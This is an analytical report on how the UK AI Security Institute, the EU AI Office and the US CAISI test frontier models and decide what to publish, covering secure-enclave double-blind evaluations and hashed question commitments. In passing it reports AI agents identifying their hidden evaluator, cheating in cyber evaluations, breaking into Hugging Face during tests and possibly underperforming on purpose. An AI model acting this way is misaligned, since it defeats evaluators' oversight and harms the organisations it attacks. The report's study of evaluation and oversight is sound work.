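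AISI discloses much more about cyberattacks than about biology. The Trends Report gave the headline findings that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work. AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 were about filtering a model's training data and controlling access to biological AI tools. Its list of posts includes nothing on biology as detailed as the step counts for The Last Ones. The difference is reasonable if it reflects what readers could do with the information. Companies can respond to a cyber finding by repairing their systems, but a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen would probably be most useful to someone trying to make one.

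The models under test can also threaten confidentiality, so an evaluator whose existence was secret would have to hide it from them as well as from journalists. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

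### Zero Energy: what readers can check

The December 2026 test on the hardened Zero Energy network shows how much readers must take on trust even when AISI publishes a result in detail. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that would give them control of the research systems. AISI set this objective without planting a route to it. Most of the published details in the table come from *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Help Net Security and Mathur.

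| Part of the result | What AISI published | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Separate corporate, management and research areas, with single sign-on and automated protection on computers | That AISI set up these defences properly |
| Success | 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 out of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-5.6 Sol | That the models did not cheat |
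| Cost | 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | That AISI counted tokens and costs correctly |
| Methods | The models tested hypotheses and built their own tools | That none of AISI's earlier networks had produced such behaviour |
| Weak points | No human defenders, a misconfigured router, a Windows security feature switched off and a narrow goal | That AISI found and disclosed every important flaw |

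Readers can compare the median run's cost, about $2.30 per million tokens, with OpenAI's prices. Security specialists can judge whether the listed defences resemble those of a real company. AISI pointed out that most organisations now rely on cloud services, which the test lacked. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment as AISI ran it, because the public versions of the models have safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI also plans further versions of Zero Energy, which gives it a reason to keep the network's exact contents private.

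In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so whether a run counts as a success depends partly on how carefully AISI read the record of what the model did. But AISI also published several facts that made its own work look worse, including the router mistake and a failed forecast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. These admissions make it less likely that AISI chose only flattering facts, though they don't prove that the scores are right.

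Other organisations saw more than the public did. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped to review the network's security design, and the American company SpecterOps helped to build it. Both can judge the test's difficulty better than an ordinary reader, but neither is fully independent of the test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings before he spoke about AI on the Monday, a day before the public did. It also reports that OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI would have had a motive to dispute a mistaken result, so the lack of a dispute in this reply is modest evidence that the result was sound.

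AISI's research agenda suggests that detailed findings normally go to the developer, other parts of the British government, the US government and national security partners. It does not commit AISI to giving each of them the complete record of every test.

### How being public has helped

When AISI's first chair arrived in government in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It was advertising jobs in London and preparing to open an office in San Francisco, near the companies it competed with for staff. In November 2024, it also offered to pay outsiders for new kinds of tests, which it could not have done if its existence had been secret.

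Being public has helped AISI less in getting access to models. It has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Anthropic and OpenAI also work with it voluntarily. These arrangements did not protect its access in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

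On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treated this as the end of an American block, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan did not list all the models AISI now had. He was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Because AISI was a public body, journalists could ask a minister whether it still had access.

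Agreements with foreign institutes also depend partly on AISI having a name. On 25 May 2026 Narayan and an Australian minister signed a memorandum in Canberra between AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two bodies agreed to share information on what advanced models can do, work together on testing methods and exchange research findings. The agreement also allows staff exchanges. On 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to ensure that companies develop advanced AI safely and that governments understand its risks.

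AISI's closest foreign partner has been the American centre. Together they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the two models were released in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills. AISI could have done this work without being public, but a published agreement lets Parliament and the press ask what it has produced and shows other governments whom to approach. In November Burnham said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries.

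### Voluntary access and voluntary publication

AISI is not a regulator, so it has no pass mark that developers must meet. Its critics think this leaves it too dependent on the companies. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not brought a bill to Parliament more than a year later, and proposed making AISI the regulator. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

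In his October speech, Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

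Turning AISI into a regulator might secure its access but damage the cooperation it has now. Developers let it switch off their filters because they regard it as a trusted partner, and they might be less open with a body that could fine them. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans to split the work between a new regulator, which would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government had not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover, so the proposal is not evidence that such a split works.

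Publication is also voluntary. AISI says it shares many of its tools and findings so that everyone can benefit, and its record in 2026 largely supports this, but it chooses which ones to share. One example is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI released on 30 November. The directors warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The public could read this advice because Burnham had asked AISI to publish it, but a prime minister who found it inconvenient could have kept it private.

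The Justice and Security Act 2013 requires each report from the Intelligence and Security Committee to include a statement of whether anything was left out. No statute puts a similar duty on AISI, but Parliament could require it to state each year how many models it had tested and for how many it had published results. These figures would show the public how much AISI was holding back without revealing test questions or companies' secrets.

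## Testing when both the model and the test are secret

Readers of AISI's reports have to accept scores from questions they cannot see, because developers could train their next models on published questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks are meant to avoid this problem but create a problem of trust. Developers also need to protect their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The evaluator can send its questions to the developer's servers and rely on a promise not to keep them, or the developer can hand over the weights and rely on the evaluator's security. Since 2024, several evaluators have tried a way of testing that avoids both arrangements.

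### The trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined

The method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor. The enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it, and it can issue a signed certificate of the software it is running. In 2024 AISI and Anthropic tried this out with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with other organisations' confidential data. They used an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe these steps:

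1. Anthropic put its model on its own server and AISI did the same with its questions. Each also supplied a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the test code, and submitted it with rules about what could go into the enclave and what could come out.
3. Both sides read the code and approved it. They could also check the enclave's certificate to confirm that its software was what they expected.
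4. The model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the approved code.
5. Only the agreed result left the enclave, and it went to the researcher who had started the test. The enclave then shut down and erased the rest.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read AISI's test code but not the questions, and that running the evaluation took under two hours. By the team's own figures, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

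However, neither side used secret material in the trial. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had made public years earlier, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five questions from CAMEL Biology, a public collection, stood in for AISI's confidential ones. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on a computation and run it without exchanging their material, but not that either would risk a valuable model or a dangerous set of questions this way.

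Frontier models also pose technical problems that GPT-2 does not. They need many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, but a company would want to hide its own model's design. Older enclaves also had security flaws, some of which let attackers infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Beers and Toner were more optimistic. They wrote that large models would require significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". The team's own list of open problems makes this doubtful. OpenMined also lists the Georgetown centre where Beers and Toner worked as an early supporter of its software.

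### Later tests with real secrets

CAISI began its own work with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on testing AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, and gave national security as one possible reason. CAISI planned to use the research to develop voluntary standards. The announcement named no model and gave no date for results, so it is evidence of American interest in the method but does not yet establish that the method works.

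The first test with real secrets on both sides followed that summer. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded in January 2026, supplied questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A named government body had therefore tested a company's secret model with questions the company was not supposed to see. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone.

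*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains what makes the enclave's certificate credible. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing certificates. The manufacturer also publishes documents that authenticate this key. As each layer of software loads, the chip records its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and check that it produces the same hash. Each side does this, or asks someone it trusts to do it, before sending in its secrets.

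The design also lets both sides hide parts of their code. Before anyone approves the code, a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This lets an evaluator accept code it cannot read in full.

The Gemini test fell short of this design in three ways. Some of Google's software stayed closed to inspection, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code. Google's own services also signed and checked the certificate. This last weakness is serious because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, as long as the chip's manufacturer does not help that company. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and had the most obvious motive to look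 at the questions.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports the narrower claim that an accidental leak had become unlikely. AVERI had knowingly accepted uninspected code and still had to trust Google not to cheat. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an employer, so its admissions are more convincing than the announcement.

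An evaluator that can't see the weights also can't easily tell whether the company has loaded the model it sells. Beers and Toner suggested that future versions could prevent a company from swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions techniques that might detect large changes to the weights from a model's answers alone, but their limits are poorly understood. There has been little research on whether they would reveal smaller changes, such as new hidden instructions or filters.

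In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* could cite only the test of a small model, and said the method would need significant efficiency gains before it suited frontier systems. The Gemini test was a large step beyond GPT-2, but Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family already a year old, and it ran on one chip. Citing NVIDIA's measurements, Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5 per cent. They now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Models with trillions of parameters would still need encrypted clusters of chips. Neither trial was as long or complex as AISI's Zero Energy test.

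Evaluators also don't need an enclave if both sides trust the same host. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which volunteers submit models or private datasets and NIST runs the models on the datasets. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST publishes an overview and the task specifications but withholds the data from developers. This is much simpler than an enclave, but the developer must give its model to the government.

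### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

All these arrangements mainly reassure the evaluator and the developer. To convince the public that its questions are sound, an evaluator can use a simpler tool, the cryptographic commitment. Suppose the Model Testing Office has written 200 questions for a new test. It adds a long random string to each question and its answer, calculates a hash of each combined text, and publishes all 200 hashes before it tests any model. Nobody can feasibly recover a text from its hash or find a different text with the same hash. Without the random string, someone who guessed a question could check the guess against the published list.

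After the test, the office opens 20 of the questions by publishing their text, answers and random strings. Anyone can recalculate the 20 fingerprints and compare them with the list. The office must not choose which questions to open, because it would choose good ones. It could announce beforehand that a later public lottery draw will decide which questions are opened.

If 20 of the 200 questions are flawed, for instance because the official answer is wrong, the other 180 are sound. There are C(200,20) ways to choose 20 questions from 200, and C(180,20) of them contain only sound questions. The probability that the sample contains at least one flawed question is therefore:

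1 − C(180,20)/C(200,20) ≈ 0.89

Going through the sample one question at a time gives the same result. The first question is sound with probability 180/200, the second with probability 179/199 if the first was sound, and so on down to 161/181. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about 0.11, so the office has an 11 per cent chance of hiding all its mistakes.

The sample is much less likely to reveal a problem when only a few questions are flawed. The probability of finding at least one flawed question falls to about 41 per cent if there are five and 10 per cent if there is only one. Opening 40 questions would raise the original 89 per cent to 99 per cent, but the office would then have to replace a fifth of its test. A clean sample also doesn't prove that the rest of the test is clean. Even if 26 questions were flawed, a sample of 20 would miss them all about 5 per cent of the time.

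These figures assume that whoever reads a flawed question will recognise the flaw. Recognising a flaw in a question about growing a virus may take a virologist, and the office could not safely publish such a question. It could show the sampled questions to reviewers with security clearance instead, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

The fingerprints prove that the office fixed its questions in advance, but not that it put those questions to the model or reported the score correctly. An enclave could help show that the model was given the same questions if the approved code checked them against the published fingerprints before running the test. The office could also prepare several tests and report only the one with the most convenient result, unless it had to account for every set of fingerprints it published.

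A test can also measure the wrong danger even if all 200 of its questions are flawless. If the questions cover facts about pathogens but an attacker's main obstacle is laboratory skill, the score will mislead even though every question opened for inspection is correct. Outsiders need at least an outline of the office's risk model to notice this.

### Old questions, outside reviewers and public summaries

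Evaluators have other ways to earn trust, which differ in what they prove and who can check.

| Method | What it can prove | To whom | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave certificate | Which software ran on the hidden model and questions | The evaluator and developer, and anyone else who can inspect the software | Whether the questions are any good |
| Commitment and random sample | That the evaluator fixed the questions in advance and the opened ones are sound | Anyone able to judge the questions | Whether the score is correct |
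| Retired questions | What an earlier test contained | Anyone able to judge the questions | Whether the current test is similar |
| Cleared reviewers | Whether the full test and results stand up to expert examination | The reviewers themselves | For everyone else, whether the reviewers are competent and independent |
| Public summary | Only what the evaluator is willing to claim | Anyone who reads it | Whether the claim is true |

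An evaluator that regularly replaces its questions can publish the old ones. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve sets so that it could rotate the questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Publishing a whole retired set would show readers the bad questions as well as the good ones, and researchers could repeat the test on older models that had never trained on it. If the evaluator had published fingerprints of the set beforehand, it could not quietly drop the embarrassing questions. But by the time the questions appear, people may have stopped using the model. Questions about weapons would also still be unsafe to publish after they were retired.

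Cleared outside reviewers can see the whole test while it is in use. One American proposal would give this role to federally funded research centres. Reviewers can check whether the questions measure the right danger, which cannot be established from a certificate or a fingerprint. The value of their approval depends on what they were allowed to examine. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed selected parts of Google's Private AI Compute system, including the source code of one server, and published a list of those parts so that readers could tell what it had not covered.

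The scope of a review can leave out something important even when it is public. In August 2026 three researchers published a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. But MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. A government that lets reviewers examine its AI testing body could restrict them in the same way, so it should publish what they may and may not examine.

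Reviewers also need some independence from the people they review. Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, said AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. For larger-scale auditing, he suggested that companies might pay for their auditors but not choose them. Similar reasoning applies to a ministry that reviews its own evaluator. Parliament could choose the reviewers instead, though ministers would still control their security clearances.

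Publishing a summary of confidential results is the easiest method, but a summary alone provides the least evidence. In the Gemini test, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public knows that the test took place but not how safe the model was. A score could have been published without revealing the questions. When MLCommons tests systems with AILuminate, it keeps questions hidden but publishes an overall safety grade and a grade for each hazard.

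A published result can also be too vague to use. Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Bowen and colleagues criticised it for reporting the results in one sentence, that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers at least report whether a model crossed a specific threshold, and give the full methods and results to bodies such as AISI if they are too sensitive to publish. A government evaluator could follow the same rule and give its full results to cleared reviewers. Its public summary could also name the version of the model and state how many questions the test used.

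From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish a summary of each. Such summaries are easier to believe if someone who has read the full report is free to contradict them in public. When a government evaluator publishes a summary, the developer can sometimes contradict it, but has no reason to do so if the summary makes its model look better than the full report does.

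## The European AI Office: powers set in public law, case files confidential

The European AI Office enforces the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Unlike AISI, which has no statute, the AI Office works under legislation that sets out when it may test a model, what a company must hand over and how large a fine can be. Most of what the office learns about a particular company stays confidential.

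### What the law makes public and what it protects

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, which is published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of legislation. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* includes a definition under which "AI Office" in the AI Act means the Commission. Article 64 gives the office the job of building the EU's expertise in AI. The office's existence and purpose are public, and the Commission lists its six units and two advisers online.

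Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents that show whether a developer complies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. These rules are public, but the companies' replies are confidential.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, gives the office the power to test a model when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

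The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission had consulted on a draft, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code. It can also order the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the testers do. Other evaluators have to seek a promise that the developer will do this, though the AI Office would still need some way to check that the developer had obeyed. Neither text contains test questions, scoring rules or a score at which a model would count as too dangerous.

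Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect confidentiality. The list of protected information in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* starts with trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, also mentions national security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. These categories are probably broad enough to cover the office's own test questions.

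Companies may be tempted to label too much of their information confidential, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade-secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce. The implementing regulation partly addresses this problem. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

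Article 101 limits fines to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The limit and the grounds for a fine are public, but the case file is not. Even the accused company sees documents containing other people's business secrets only in redacted form. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions but may not show them to the company.

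### An evaluation from alert to outcome

Suppose a company sells a model that seems able to break into hospital computers. The office receives a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The office must then consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, before evaluating the model. The table shows what the law would let each group learn from then on.

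| Step | The company | National authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office consults the Board | Nothing yet | That the office is considering an evaluation | Nothing |
| The office discusses safeguards with the company (optional) | Which risks and internal tests interest the office | Whatever the office shares | Nothing |
| The Commission demands access | The reasons, the deadline, the possible fines and the kind of access | Whatever the office shares | Nothing, unless the Commission announces it |
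| The Commission appoints experts | Who they are, so that it can object to a lack of independence | Whatever the office shares | Perhaps the names on a general list of experts |
| The experts test the model | That testing is under way, but not the questions if the logs are off | Whatever the office shares | Nothing |
| The tests find no problem | Possibly only that no further action follows | Whatever the office shares | Possibly nothing, ever |
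| The Commission proposes a fine | Its preliminary findings and access to the file | Whatever the office shares | Whatever the Commission announces |
| The company appeals | The Commission's full reasons for the fine | The judgment | The judgment |

The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order the company to keep the model off the European market without waiting for these steps, as soon as there is initial evidence of a breach. The public would then at least notice that the model was unavailable.

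Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's results or to announce that one took place. A hospital that uses a model could not tell whether the office had found nothing wrong with it or had never tested it. The Commission may still choose to publish its findings, and Mondaq expects it to publicise some measures against named companies.

### The first months of enforcement

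The office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the public found out, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient.

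The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, whereas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission can fine these developers for not replying, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in the Act means a request companies are free to ignore.

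Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about security and about 20 received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, how companies use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

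When Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the Commission's requests in August, Virkkunen would not say which companies had received them. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

Confidentiality law is a weak explanation for this reticence. On 2 December, the Commission publicly named Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta as recipients of requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The August questions went to about ten developers and covered general practices. Naming a company might be riskier if the questions concerned an unrepaired weakness in one of its models.

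On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen revealed this to four journalists in Lisbon and said the office was still analysing the August replies. She also said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and she explained that they did not always know what their agents were doing.

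Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine on a model developer. Its power to demand access to a model is therefore still untested, as far as the public knows.

The extent of that power is also disputed. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the office's authority because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the same uncertainty as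 central to the case. If the lawyers are right, the office has no power over the stage at which AISI does much of its most useful work.

### Staff, contractors and methods

Published staff figures vary. The office reports more than 125 employees on its web page. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that there were more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures do not show how many people can run a difficult test.

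The office relies partly on contractors for cyber testing. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* names them as two technology companies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. They will build evaluation tools, study how AI could help attackers, and assess models when the office asks. Because the contractors are named, outsiders can look for conflicts of interest, such as a contractor that also sells services to an AI developer. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties over at least the previous 12 months when it appoints independent experts.

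The Commission is even more open about its scientific advisers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission also publishes the names, biographies and declarations of interest of all 60 members of the Scientific Panel, who have signed confidentiality declarations. The list includes Abate, so readers can see that an adviser to the office also belongs to the panel that is supposed to advise it independently, and can ask how the two roles fit together.

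The Act also sets one public criterion, presuming that a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties. A developer could deliberately stay just below this threshold, but only by training with less computing power, which usually produces a weaker model. It could evade a threshold based on test scores much more easily, by making its model score badly on purpose, so this example does not settle whether a government should publish that kind of threshold.

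The office has disclosed much less about how it will test models. In October 2026 it published a legal study, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for companies on who should manage risk. Virkkunen said that companies had also received guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Both documents concern the companies' duties, and outside researchers still cannot compare the office's own test procedures with AISI's published accounts of its evaluations.

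### Is a law-bound evaluator too slow?

Critics can point to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026. By May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act was already law, but the Commission's power to demand access had not yet taken effect. OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily offered the Commission access to another model.

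Procedure still takes time now that the power is in force. Eleven weeks after the August requests, the office was analysing the replies. If it allowed two weeks for access, six for testing, four to write preliminary findings and three for the company's answer, it could not decide on a fine for another 15 weeks. OpenAI produced a successor to GPT-6 Astra in less time than that. However, most of these steps delay punishment more than testing. The office can evaluate a model without first opening proceedings, and an emergency order does not have to wait for the company's written defence.

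The objection about classified information is harder to assess. AISI has close links to GCHQ, but the EU has no comparable intelligence agency, and its member states decide which secrets to share with it. The Act provides for the protection of classified information, but the public does not know how much the office receives. The office would not need classified information to measure whether a model can break into a network, but without it, the office would find it harder to judge which hostile groups are seeking that ability, and so which tests to run first.

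Defenders of the European system answer that companies know the rules in advance and can challenge a decision in court. A developer can also object to an expert who works for a competitor, which would be difficult if it did not know who was testing its model. These rights make compulsory access easier to justify. Developers can refuse to give AISI access, so they have less need for a right of appeal.

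The public gains less from these safeguards than companies do. It can read the rules, complain to the office and follow any court case, but it has no right to see what a test found. AISI has published detailed results on named models, while the AI Office has published none. This may be partly because the office's powers are only a few months old. A regulator that may later have to defend a fine in court also has a reason to say little while a case is open, though not about a model it has tested and cleared.

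## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: from public reports to silence

In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the American AI evaluator, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre still tested models and kept its public page on the website of NIST, its parent agency. The EU's AI Act fixes the AI Office's powers, but no statute sets out CAISI's tasks, so the administration could change what the centre published without asking Congress.

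### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI jointly tested American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. After that, the evaluations on NIST's list of the centre's publications were of Chinese models, and the first covered several from the company DeepSeek. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also described on its research blog how AI models cheat in evaluations.

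Even then, publication depended on the Commerce Department's leaders. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### The agreements of May 2026

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced on 5 May 2026 covered testing before and after release. CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic now also reflected Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Testing often involved models with reduced safeguards and could take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI could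 therefore share what it learned from a test with much of the government without publishing anything.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST's publication list includes only a handful of them, so the public had seen only a small part of the centre's findings even before the halt.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later that month. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the department gave no explanation, and the agreements were missing from NIST's list on 4 June. Removing the announcement concealed very little, because a press-release service had distributed the full text and Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, had summarised the terms a day after NIST published them.

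### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a new framework for testing advanced models. Its article, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. White House officials had also ordered the removal of the May announcement. Inside the government, CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies. Two sources later told Transformer that the testing had continued.

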